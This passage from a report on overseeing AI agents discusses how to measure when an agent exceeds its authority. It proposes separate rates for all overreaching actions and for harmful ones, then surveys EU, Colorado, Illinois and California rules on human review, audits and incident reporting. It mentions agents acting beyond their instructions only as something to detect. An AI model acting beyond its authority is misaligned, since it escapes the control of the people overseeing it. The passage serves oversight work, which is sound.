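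The last difference, which affects every number in the plan, is that no test comparable to a biopsy can settle whether an agent exceeded its authority. Pinterest has policy experts label a reference set and compares the language model with the majority vote of three people. Even that vote differs measurably from a single person's verdict. An AI operator can use the same method if it keeps in mind that the reference set records its own policy. It would be more honest to publish two rates, one for all actions beyond the agent's instructions and one for actions that caused harm. If the two differ by a factor of five, readers will learn more from the gap than from either rate.

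### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output. For remote biometric identification, the Act generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

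These duties start on December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Listed systems on the market before the 2027 date are covered only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

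The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* gives the most practical definition of human review. The reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, must consider the available primary evidence, and must not default to the system's output. From January 1, 2027, people who receive an unfavourable automated decision about matters such as jobs, loans or housing can ask for such a review, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The law excludes content moderation, cybersecurity and money-laundering controls, so it would not cover most of the flags in this plan. A legal challenge by xAI could delay the start, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (May 2026).

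Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of the largest AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From January 1, 2028, developers of the most heavily trained models with over $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year to examine their compliance and internal controls. These developers must also report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having enough information to reasonably believe it happened. New York sets the same limit, while California allows 15 days. A severe flag that goes unread for a week may not start the 72-hour period, so the law gives developers little reason to read flags faster, and operators need to set their own time limits for reading them.

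California has chosen voluntary assessment. SB 813, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets up a system of independent organisations to assess AI models, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The state has until January 1, 2028 to certify these organisations. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive.

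None of these laws sets a daily limit on flags per reviewer, a sample size for unflagged sessions, or an acceptable miss rate. An Illinois auditor will have to judge a developer's controls without such numbers. A developer can much more easily show that its controls work if it has kept its sampling results and its reasons for closing flags.
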